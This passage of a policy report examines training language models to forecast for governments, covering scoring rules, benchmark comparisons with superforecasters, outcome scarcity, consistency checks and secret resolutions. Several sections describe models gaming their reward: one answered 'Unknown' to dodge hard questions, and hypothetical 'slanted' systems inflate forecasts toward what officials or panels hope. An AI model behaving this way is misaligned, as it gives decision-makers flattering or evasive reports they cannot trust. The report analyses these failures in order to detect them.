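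The October 2026 system by Afifi and colleagues learned to do its own research. The model decided what to look up, which pages to open and when to stop, and its reward depended only on the final forecast. In the other experiments, models were given evidence that someone else had gathered, so training could not improve how they searched. After training on 2,113 Polymarket questions, the system's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

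This small model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. The lead is tiny for a test of 265 questions, and both scores are worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The questions were hard, since the researchers had dropped any for which the market already put one outcome above 90%, but the market still scored 0.189 on them. The experiment is better evidence that training can improve search habits and calibration than that the resulting forecasts are accurate.

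### Why forecasts go to extremes

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but the training algorithm can undo that incentive. When Turtel and colleagues (2025) used standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case the model reasoned that an event was extremely unlikely and then gave it a probability of 0.

The overconfidence comes from the step in which GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of a coup, and half of the model's drafts give 10% while the other half give 0%. Nine times in ten there is no coup, and the 0% drafts score better by 0.01. One time in ten there is a coup, and the 10% drafts score better by 0.19 (a Brier score of 0.81 against 1). On average the 10% drafts do better, because 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019 is more than 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. After the division,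 however, the better drafts get +1 and the worse drafts get −1, whatever the margin. The 0% drafts score better nine times in ten, so training pushes the model toward certainty.

Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%. It also made training less stable, and some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such answers, and in the larger training run 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. Mantic also left out the division, as did Chandak and colleagues. Turtel and colleagues left it out when they compared scoring rules. They also left out the penalty for straying from the original model, because it makes a model trade accuracy for closeness to its old forecasts.

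The choice of scoring rule still matters in practice. In that comparison, gpt-oss-120b was trained with five strictly proper rules on the same data. The calibration error ranged from 0.043 with the logarithmic score to 0.095 with a rule most sensitive to forecasts near 50%. The Brier reward gave the best Brier score and discrimination. Most rules had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

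Training on open-ended questions can also teach a model to avoid answering. Chandak and colleagues first tried the two-part reward from the earlier section, which has an expected value of r² when an answer has probability r of being right. The trained model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. The reward gave little incentive to attempt hard questions, since raising r from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to its expected value. Adding one point for a correct answer increases that gain to 0.0575 without changing the incentive to state an honest confidence. With that change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

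### When calibration gets worse

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) found that training on outcomes can make calibration worse even with a proper scoring rule. They studied forecasts made during American football games of which team would win. Their explanation is that a single result is a very noisy guide to the right probability and that the updates damage the model's written reasoning.

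To fix this, the researchers replaced the single result with a frequency. Suppose that teams with a three-point lead and ten minutes left have won 70% of past games. The reward then depends on how close the model's forecast is to 70%, rather than to the 0 or 1 of this game. The best forecast on average is still 70%, but the model is no longer penalized for forecasting 70% whenever the leading team loses. The researchers also avoided applying updates to the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by updating only on the final forecast. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market.

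Ceasefires don't provide thousands of similar cases, as football does. An agency could count how often past ceasefires lasted six months, but it would have to decide which ones resemble the current case. That choice would largely determine the forecast and could bias it toward a preferred answer. The method of keeping training updates off the reasoning is easier to transfer. Singh and colleagues found that forecasts still followed from the reasoning under this method, but not after ordinary training. A minister needs that connection because the explanation in an assessment is supposed to be the reason for the number.

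A forecast can also score well despite bad reasoning. Afifi and colleagues published a transcript in which their trained model forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether President Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The leak filter blocked both pages the model tried to open. The model then relied on Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 and an article from August 2024, and at one point its reasoning discussed what Trump would do if elected in 2024. It gave a probability of 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast earned an excellent Brier score of 0.04, although a reviewer of tradecraft would have rejected the analysis.

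Some developers now reward the reasoning as well. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, published in November 2026, trained a model from the newer Qwen3.6 family and used another language model to assign rewards from a rubric. This resembles an automated tradecraft review and could likewise reward box-ticking.

### Level with the best humans

The best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best human ones on short-range public questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, releases new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and similar sites, and half from data series such as share prices and counts of armed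 clashes. The top system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

"Indistinguishable" here means the data could not rule out equal accuracy. This doesn't prove equality, but the institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of human and AI entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest covers only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups,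 calls such results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

Metaculus runs a stricter test, FutureEval, in which a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In the newest results, published on 1 December, the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually.

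### The objection about the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and mostly alone. They normally work in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives, and the ACE tournament showed that teamwork helps. The AI systems had two more years to improve and answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

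The institute had listed the old baseline among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment expected that repeating the same design would leave the main flaw in place.

The adjustment seems to hold up fairly well. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts, found that the difficulty of the superforecasters' mix of market questions had almost no effect on their result. However, published scores from different months are not comparable, because the benchmark rescales everyone's scores as its pool of questions changes. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August although their forecasts had not changed.

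Much of the objection does not apply to FutureEval, because its professionals make new forecasts each season. Good Judgment cited these contests in July as evidence that humans were leading "by a large margin". Humans did have a large lead until the middle of 2025, but they did not have one in either 2026 contest.

### The objection about market prices

For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants a market price recorded ten days before forecasts are due. An earlier analysis by the institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Good Judgment therefore asked whether the top systems were forecasting or just repeating the market. It also pointed to a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did only as well as the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers.

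Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than that, so most forecasters would have done better to copy the price. No entry was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and both were significantly better than the price if tested on their own. Dominus considers it fair to test them separately because others had singled them out beforehand.

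A system that only copies the market price can't beat it, so copying doesn't explain Cassi's lead. The human superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% looked about right. But weaker systems gain a lot from seeing the price. ForecastBench's own baseline models score 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, where always answering 50% scores 50.

This matters more for governments than for comparing humans with machines. There is no busy betting market on whether a little-known militia will accept a ceasefire, and an agency may not want to reveal its interest by starting one. Afifi and colleagues found that hiding the market price worsened the Brier scores of leading general models by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the largest gain they measured from training. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reports that GPT-5.5 with research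 tools scored 0.071 worse than the market on questions from a Polymarket simulation. An agency should therefore test a system without market prices before relying on it for questions that have no market.

### What outcome training contributes

Most contest successes come from strong general models, search tools and combined forecasts. In a fall 2025 cup, Mantic beat the Metaculus community's combined forecast and most professionals without training a model on outcomes. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Torchcast, which held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July, combines commercial models with some it trained itself, so outsiders can't tell how much the training added.

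Mantic's training experiment best separates the effect of outcome training from that of research and forecasting tools. Training added about 7 points when the model had the tools but only 3 when it didn't, and the trained model without tools never matched the untrained model with them. Chandak and colleagues also found that giving models relevant news articles raised accuracy by 9% to 18%.

It is less clear which details of the search matter. In the spring 2026 FutureEval, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model with different search setups, and the differences in their scores were small enough to be noise. But Metaculus concluded from a survey of 39 bot makers from the previous fall that design choices around the model matter much more once everyone uses a leading model. Perhaps any decent search tool is good enough, and how a bot uses the results matters more.

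Outcome training made Mantic's model useful in combination with others. The best mix of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model was about as accurate as the others but made different mistakes, so the errors partly cancel out when the forecasts are averaged. But adding forecasters doesn't always help. In the summer FutureEval, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, while a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with them.

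General models are catching up with specialized forecasting systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated in November 2026 that they were only about six months behind on ordinary questions. It found less reason for confidence about conditional forecasts, such as what would happen if a policy were adopted.

Governments can already buy such forecasts. Mantic has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But a vendor's system may depend on outside models and live web searches, which could expose what an agency is asking about. The models in the training experiments had downloadable weights, so an agency could train and run them on its own classified network. Outcome training may therefore be more useful to that agency than it has been to the winners of public contests.

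## What can be done when outcomes come late, seldom or never?

Outcome training worked in those experiments because developers had thousands of resolved questions to train on. Many of the questions intelligence services face can't supply such data. Some answers come too late, because the agency will have replaced the model that made a five-year forecast about an alliance by the time the forecast comes due. Some events, such as coups and wars, are too rare to provide many outcomes, however long the agency waits. Other questions, such as why a president accepted a ceasefire, may never be answered.

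Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organization, points out that even precisely worded long-range forecasts can be hard to check if the information needed is secret, untrustworthy or no longer collected.

Waiting helps with delay but does little for scarcity and nothing for a missing answer, so each remedy has to fit the problem.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance and a slanted system reports 40%. The slant worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01 per question. On any single question, though, the honest report scores 0.07 better if the event doesn't happen and 0.13 worse if it does. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.09, about nine times the expected difference.

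Averaging over n questions divides that standard deviation by √n. The expected gap of 0.01 reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, at about 340 questions. Even then, bad luck would leave about half of all such tests below the threshold. An evaluator who wants to catch the slant four times out of five (80% power) needs about 660. The general formula is

n = 4z²q(1 − q)/d²,

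where q is the probability the evidence supports, d is the distortion, and z is 2 for the lower standard and 2.8 for the higher one. Halving the distortion quadruples the number of questions.

| Report when the evidence supports 30% | Questions for two standard errors | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1,340 | 2,640 |
| 40% | 340 | 660 |
| 50% | 84 | 165 |
| 80% | 14 | 27 |

The Canadian unit described earlier produced about 220 scorable forecasts a year. At that rate, detecting a ten-point slant with 80% power would take three years, and few AI models stay in service that long. Slant is even harder to detect in forecasts of rare events. If the true chance of war is 1% per country per year, distinguishing an honest forecast of 1% from an inflated one of 2% at two standard errors takes about 1,600 country-years of data.

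These figures also assume that the questions are independent, but one crisis can decide many of them. If an evaluator asks m questions about each crisis, and the score differences within a crisis have correlation ρ, the effective number of questions is n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ten questions on each of 34 crises and a correlation of 0.3, the 340 questions carry about as much information as 92 independent ones.

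A more direct test can recover some of the loss. Comparing the Brier scores of a 30% and a 40% forecast tests whether events happened more or less than 35% of the time, which is only five points from the true rate. The calibration check for welcome events, described earlier, compares the system's average forecast with how often those events happened. That gap is ten points, so about 84 independent questions are enough to put it two standard errors from zero. The evaluator would also need a set of unwelcome outcomes, to rule out a general habit of overestimating.

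### Storing forecasts until the answers arrive

The simplest response to delay is to save each forecast and grade it later. *FutureWorld* does this on a one-day cycle. At 8 p.m. the model searches the web and forecasts events due the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas will be 84–85°F. At 8:30 p.m. the following day, software looks up the answers, grades the stored forecasts and updates the model.

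The system generates about 2,000 usable questions a day but keeps only 500, chosen to balance subjects and avoid near-duplicates. Over five days of observation, it discarded the 36% of questions that had no answer available on time, which left about 320 a day. Three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) trained this way for eight days, and their accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. The models could look up betting odds during their searches, so part of the gain may come from learning to find those odds.

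Governments often delay or withhold bad news, unlike weather services, which publish on schedule. Discarding questions whose answers arrive late may therefore remove the ones an intelligence agency cares about most. *FutureWorld* treats longer delays as an unsolved limitation.

Training on a forecast six months after it was made is harder than saving it. Reinforcement learning changes how likely a model is to write the words in the old forecast, and a model that has changed a lot since then might never write them. An agency could instead save the question and evidence from March, then have the new model make its own forecast from them in September. This amounts to the training on past events described earlier.

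### Several forecasts of one event

When outcomes are scarce, a model needs to learn more from each one. *AlphaBet* has a model forecast the same event on several dates, each time searching only the articles published by then, and scores every forecast against the eventual outcome. Its 1,028 training events provided 3,965 dated forecasting tasks.

The experiment also included a version trained on a single date per event, with the same number of updates. On 230 later events, training on several dates instead improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626, on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2. The gain was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the end, but only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. This is encouraging because early forecasts are the ones a minister can act on.

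Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from stating better probabilities. When the researchers gave both models identical articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Other models' scores improved by only 0.01 to 0.02 when they forecast from articles the trained model had found instead of those the untrained model had found. A notebook that carried the model's beliefs from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because the training didn't reward notes that improved later forecasts.

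The method does not create new outcomes. If a coup surprises everyone, all four forecasts push the model in the same direction because they share one outcome. *AlphaBet* accounts for this in its confidence intervals by resampling whole events rather than separate forecasts. An agency that counted its dated forecasts as independent would greatly overstate its evidence.

### Early indicators

An agency can also break a distant question into nearer ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to draw simplified networks of forecasting questions, where the answer to one changes the probability of another. They worked with 21 AI experts and used the risk from AI as a case study. Metaculus based a public question series, also called *Conditional Trees* (2024), on that work. The series pairs the question of whether AI will reduce the human population below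 5,000 before 2100 with the four nearer-term indicators that were most informative in the study.

"Informative" has an exact meaning here. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question can be measured by its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. An indicator's value of information is the amount by which its answer is expected to reduce the entropy. Suppose a ceasefire has a 70% chance of holding until September, and inspectors have a 50% chance of getting access by June. If access would raise the chance to 90% and refusal would lower it to 50%, expected entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.73 bits, and the indicator is worth about 0.15 bits.

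Language models have not been very good at finding such indicators. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models propose one indicator for each of 293 prediction-market questions, then measured how far the market moved when the indicator resolved. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007, and picking the largest market move in hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only three models clearly beat random timing. Scores rose with general ability, so newer models probably do better.

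The wording of an indicator can matter as much as its subject. After the theft of jewels from the Louvre, one model's indicator was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market on whether the jewels would be recovered, and the first indicator scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after the market had adjusted to the arrests, and the second indicator scored 0.002 bits.

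Market movements are an imperfect measure, since other news may arrive on the same day. Dai and colleagues therefore also gave other models the answers to the indicators and had them forecast the original questions again. Claude Opus 4.6's indicators improved these models' Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's helped much less, although their market score was nearly as high. Many of GPT-5.4's highest-scoring indicators concerned announcements or statements of intent rather than concrete actions. An agency that chose indicators by how much they moved opinion could end up tracking such statements.

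Asking a model in advance what its forecast will depend on also works poorly. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) compared the factors that models named beforehand with the factual points on which their separate forecasts later disagreed. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if shuffled at random. The points of disagreement affect the model's answer, though they may not decide the event. An agency could have its system draft many forecasts, compare them in pairs, and use the points of disagreement as candidate indicators.

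Even good indicators leave part of the forecast unchecked. In the ceasefire example, the system's 70% comes from 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%. By June, the agency can grade the forecast about inspectors' access, but not the 90% and 50% forecasts that depend on it. A slanted system could forecast access honestly but raise the other two numbers to 95% and 65%, bringing the total to 80%. The outcome in September will test only one of those two numbers, because inspectors will either have gained access or not.

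### Testing forecasts against each other

Logical checks don't need an outcome. If a system gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of holding and, when asked separately, a 45% chance of failing, it has made a mistake whatever happens. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on ten such checks. One requires the chance of two things both happening to equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. If a system gives an 80% chance that peace will last until June and, if it does, a 75% chance that it will last until September, it must give a 60% chance for the whole period.

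To compare violations of different rules, the researchers calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the inconsistent forecasts. For an event and its opposite, with stated probabilities a and b, the profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The score is zero when the two forecasts, a and b, add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed this check on more than half of the pairs.

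Violations of some of the rules predicted accuracy well. Violations of the rule about two events correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news. The simple check on an event and its opposite did much worse, at 0.60 and −0.36. The researchers tested only a few models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that consistency causes accuracy.

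When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules they enforced, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. A system that always answers 50% passes several of the consistency checks. Rewarding a model for consistency is therefore risky, though inconsistency is still a useful warning sign. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which evaluators can use before the outcomes are known.

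For state analytic systems, these checks can catch a slant that depends on how an official phrases the question. A system that leans toward "yes" both when asked whether peace will hold and when asked whether it will collapse will give contradictory answers. But the checks can miss a slant that stays the same however the question is phrased. If the evidence supports a 30% chance of peace, a system that always gives 40% for peace and 60% for collapse will still pass.

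### Predicting another group's forecast

Some questions, such as how many lives a policy saved, never get a verifiable answer. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. An organizer divides people with strong records into two independent groups and scores each person by the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, their best guess at that group's median is usually their best guess at the truth.

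The researchers tested the idea on questions that did have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a group whose prizes depended on accuracy, on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, or on a lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 when rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 when rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 in the lottery group. Accuracy rewards did slightly better on a second measure, which used each participant's whole range of estimates.

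This is good evidence that the goal of matching an expert panel can motivate careful work on short public questions, but weaker evidence for the full method. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, notes that the setup was closer to "proxy scoring", in which a trusted estimate stands in for the outcome. The panel members in the experiment were themselves competing for accuracy, while two groups that aim only to match each other have no comparable incentive to be honest.

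Karger and colleagues then had two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimate how 13 US policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' forecasts converged, and the researchers consider the resulting policy ranking sound even in hindsight. But the true effects can't be observed, so the study mainly shows that the method is practical.

Secret information is a particular problem for reciprocal scoring, because a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't will score better by ignoring it. The researchers propose using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But an agency may allow only five people to see a sensitive source, and with the same 10% chance each, the chance that all five miss the document is 59%. Reciprocal scoring could therefore teach a system to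 discount the secret reports that justify having an intelligence service.

Other peer methods accommodate minority views better. In choice-matching, which Karger and colleagues describe, each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The person's score depends on how well the people who gave the same answer predicted everyone else's answers, so someone with an unusual view can score well by stating it. The proof that honest answers score best assumes, among other things, that everyone starts with the same expectations about how common each view is.

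### How approval returns through the panel

Peer scoring replaces the reader's opinion with that of a reference group. If the group shares the official view, peer scoring rewards agreement with that view, just as approval does. As in the earlier formula for a reward that includes approval, the system's best report is p = (q + λm)/(1 + λ), where m is now the forecast it expects from the group and λ is the weight on matching that forecast. The mathematical model in *Reciprocal Scoring* has the same form, but it leads to honest forecasts because it assumes that the other forecasters are unbiased, so m equals q on average.

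Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that the ceasefire holds, but the panel's analysts have heard the minister promise peace, and their median forecast is 55%. Even if no policymaker rates its forecasts, a system rewarded equally for accuracy and for matching the panel will report 42.5%. If the outcome is never known, only the panel counts, and the system will report 55%.

The panel can sustain this error by itself. When members are paid to match one another, any number they all expect is stable, because anyone who departs from it alone loses money. Members who can't communicate need an obvious number to settle on, such as a well-known official position. Karger and colleagues argue that including at least one forecaster whom everyone knows to be honest and hardworking can prevent stable agreement on a wrong number. They also recommend choosing people with strong records and keeping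 team membership anonymous.

A panel of AI models trained on much the same public text could also share a slant and confirm one another's forecasts without colluding.

A 2022 tournament on existential risks shows how much the choice of panel can matter. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. A system scored against specialists would therefore learn different forecasts from one scored against superforecasters. Short-term results don't show which panel to use, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall when the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's nearer-term questions. Both had underestimated AI progress, so rewarding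 either group for matching the other would have reinforced the mistake.

Participants also predicted each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. The best predictors may have understood the opposing arguments better. But people with typical opinions may also find it easier to guess what others think, in which case scoring people on these predictions partly rewards conventional opinions.

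In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using peer scores to supplement accuracy scores, not replace them. An agency could do this by including questions that will resolve soon in each panel's work, without telling the panel which questions the agency will check. If the panel's answers to those questions leaned toward what officials hoped, the agency would have reason to distrust its other answers. The agency could also recruit panelists from outside government to answer the unclassified version of a question.

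### Does skill carry over to distant and rare events?

Most of these remedies use questions that resolve soon to identify good forecasters or train good models. Whether that skill extends to distant events seems to depend on the subject. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Both sets covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 set also covered which borders would change.

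| Subject | Experts' average Brier score | Non-experts' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in proliferation beat other forecasters. They also beat a formula that always gave the true frequency of change, a figure nobody could have known at the time. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over non-specialists. Forecasts on both subjects got worse further into the future, but the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders.

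*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that the proliferation experts' lead over generalists grew at longer horizons. At 25 years, an expert would rank a country that went nuclear above one that didn't about 97% of the time, and a generalist 89%. The paper attributes such high figures partly to easy questions.

The evidence is limited. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they worked quickly. All the changes in nuclear status came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues present the study mainly as a reason to do better ones, but it does count against the view that forecasting 25 years ahead is always hopeless.

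There is less evidence for language models. *FutureWorld* found that training on yes-or-no questions also helped with multiple-choice and numerical questions, but those also resolved the next day. The longest forecast horizons in *AlphaBet* were grouped as "beyond 14 days". No five-year forecast by a model trained in either way has come due.

An agency could start by measuring, for each subject, how quickly its system's accuracy falls as forecasts extend from one month to six months to two years. A slow decline on proliferation would be some reason to trust the system's five-year forecasts about proliferation, but not its forecasts about borders. Rare events need a different test, because a system can score well on hundreds of quiet months without having learned anything about what precedes a coup. The agency would have to pool coups from many countries and decades, and decide which cases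 resemble the situation in the country it is worried about.

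## Who decides what happened when the evidence is secret or disputed?

To score a forecast, someone must record whether the event happened, as a 1 or a 0. In most of the training experiments with language models, that answer came from the news or from another model that had read the news. An intelligence service must often judge events that no newspaper covered. The people who know enough to judge may have written the forecast or may work for an official who hoped for a particular answer.

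A system trained on outcomes learns to predict these rulings, whether or not they are right. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that the ceasefire holds, and the minister's own staff decide whether it did. They always rule correctly when it holds, but one time in ten they dismiss a real collapse as a minor breach. They will rule that the ceasefire held 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of the time, so a strictly proper score gives the best expected score to a forecast of 37%. A calibration check would miss the problem because it relies on the same rulings. The minister's wishes therefore affect the reward even though nobody rates the report.

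### Public, secret and unsettled facts

Some events become public whatever anyone wants. The result of an election is in the news within days, and outsiders can check the ruling.

Other events are known only to an agency. If satellite images and an intercepted call indicate that one army has moved missiles into the ceasefire's buffer zone, very few people outside that army can tell whether a forecast of the move came true. The evidence can also be circular. The informant who warned of the move in March may be the one who confirms it in May, and if the informant invented both reports, the forecast would still look accurate. A second report helps only if it comes from a different source. In the briefs before the Iraq war, repetition made a few sources look like many.

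Some facts may never be settled, such as whether a foreign leader had decided to build a nuclear weapon. The decision might have existed only in the leader's mind, or the leader might have been deliberately putting it off. Even a captured archive might show only preparations, which are consistent with both possibilities.

### The classified market's rules

The US agencies' classified prediction market relied mainly on public events. Under its standard rule, the administrator settled questions using BBC News, Reuters and the Economist's website, or else at least two independent reports. The administrator could use other sources, such as the CIA World Factbook or Wikipedia, if they did not contradict those outlets or several classified reports. In a serious controversy, the administrator could consult outside experts or void the question.

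Although the traders had security clearances, they waited for the BBC to report what had happened. The advantage of a public source was that every trader could check it and the administrator couldn't quietly change it.

The answer could depend on how the question was worded. In one made-up example, a report's warning of widespread violence became a question about whether fighting between two groups would kill at least 100 people within a week, with at least 10 dead on each side. The criteria defined who belonged to each group and set the deadline to the second. But the question asked about fighting before 1 January 2014, while the criteria accepted fighting "on or before" that date, so it was unclear whether a battle on New Year's Day would count.

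The comparison of the market with written reports began with 105 questions. The administrator found two impossible to resolve and never needed outside experts. But the administrator had discretion in resolving the 28 loosely worded questions, such as whether part of one group would "seek to confront" another's militia. Resolving a question like that comes close to judging the group's motives.

### Experts who code outcomes later

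Canada's analysts did not write resolution criteria, so the experts who later coded the outcomes had to interpret each forecast. In one example from Mandel and Barnes, an analyst judged that distrust between a country and another group would almost certainly keep their relationship from becoming a stronger alliance. The forecast gave no deadline, so the researchers inferred one from the report, and a coder then had to decide what would count as "stronger".

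When the evidence was mixed, the coders could record a partial occurrence, a partial nonoccurrence or an unknown outcome. This lets an agency grade its reports as they stand, including forecasts that would never make the news. But the grade depends heavily on the coder. The two experts agreed 90% of the time on a sample of only 50 forecasts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

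If the two made independent errors at the same rate, 90% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 5% of the time. Errors at that rate would hardly affect a 70% forecast, since such events would appear to happen 68% of the time, but they would greatly distort forecasts of rare events. If a covert arms shipment has a 1% chance of happening and the resolver is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, the resolver will record a shipment in 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.9% of cases. A system trained on those rulings would learn to overstate the probability of a shipment about sixfold.

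Canada's outside coders graded other people's work. An agency copying this method should also hide the forecast probability from the coders, whether it is a number or a phrase like "almost certain", because they might otherwise read an ambiguous outcome in the forecast's favor.

### The questions that drop out

Both methods score only questions that someone could settle, and these are often not the questions that secret analysis exists to answer. The market's high resolution rate in the comparison came partly from the researchers' choice of statements that looked resolvable. A minister can learn who won an election from the news, but needs the intelligence service to find out about the missiles. A system could have an excellent record on elections and none on things that governments hide.

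How unsettled questions are handled can also distort the forecasts. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, people could bet on whether he had agreed to it in advance. Under the rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Fact Check*, the answer was "no" unless credible reporting broadly confirmed by 31 March that the capture was staged. The answer would also be "yes" if the US government said it had staged the operation, so a party to the event could settle the question.

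Under a rule like this, an event that stays secret counts as one that didn't happen. If a hidden arrangement has a 30% chance of existing, and a 10% chance of being revealed in time if it does exist, the best forecast is 3%. An agency that trained a system this way would teach it to predict disclosure and to dismiss well-hidden weapons programs.

Voiding unsettled questions can push forecasts the other way, even though it seems fairer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a leader has decided to build a weapon. Conclusive evidence emerges 40% of the time if the leader has decided to, but only 10% of the time if not, because it is hard to prove that nobody made a decision. Out of 100 such questions, 12 will resolve "yes", 7 will resolve "no" and 81 will be void. Training uses only the 19 that resolve, and 63% of those are "yes", so it rewards a forecast of 63% rather than 30%.

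Voiding is harmless only when both answers are equally likely to become public. An agency that knew the two disclosure rates could correct the bias by giving each ruling a weight of one divided by its rate. The 12 "yes" rulings would then count as 30 and the 7 "no" rulings as 70. But no agency can know these rates, because it doesn't know how many secret programs it has failed to discover.

### Training on secret outcomes

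Training a model on secret outcomes could also expose them, because its parameters can retain what it learned. A model trained on the missile ruling might give higher probabilities to similar moves, and a skilled user might infer why. The agency would therefore have to guard the trained model as closely as the most sensitive outcome used to train it.

That restricts where the model can run. The Defense Intelligence Agency already keeps one language model, ChatDIA, on a separate top-secret network, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*. But a top-secret clearance does not give access to everything on such a network, because agencies also divide secrets into compartments, each open only to a list of approved people. In Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised a similar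 concern that a model shared across the whole department could reveal information to staff who lack the clearance for it.

Training a separate model for each compartment would prevent this but leave each model with little data. If the Canadian unit had divided its forecasts equally among five compartments, detecting a ten-point slant in one of them would have taken 15 years instead of three. Each compartment would also need a resolver with access to it, who would probably be a colleague of the analysts, and independent resolvers are harder to find for more sensitive secrets.

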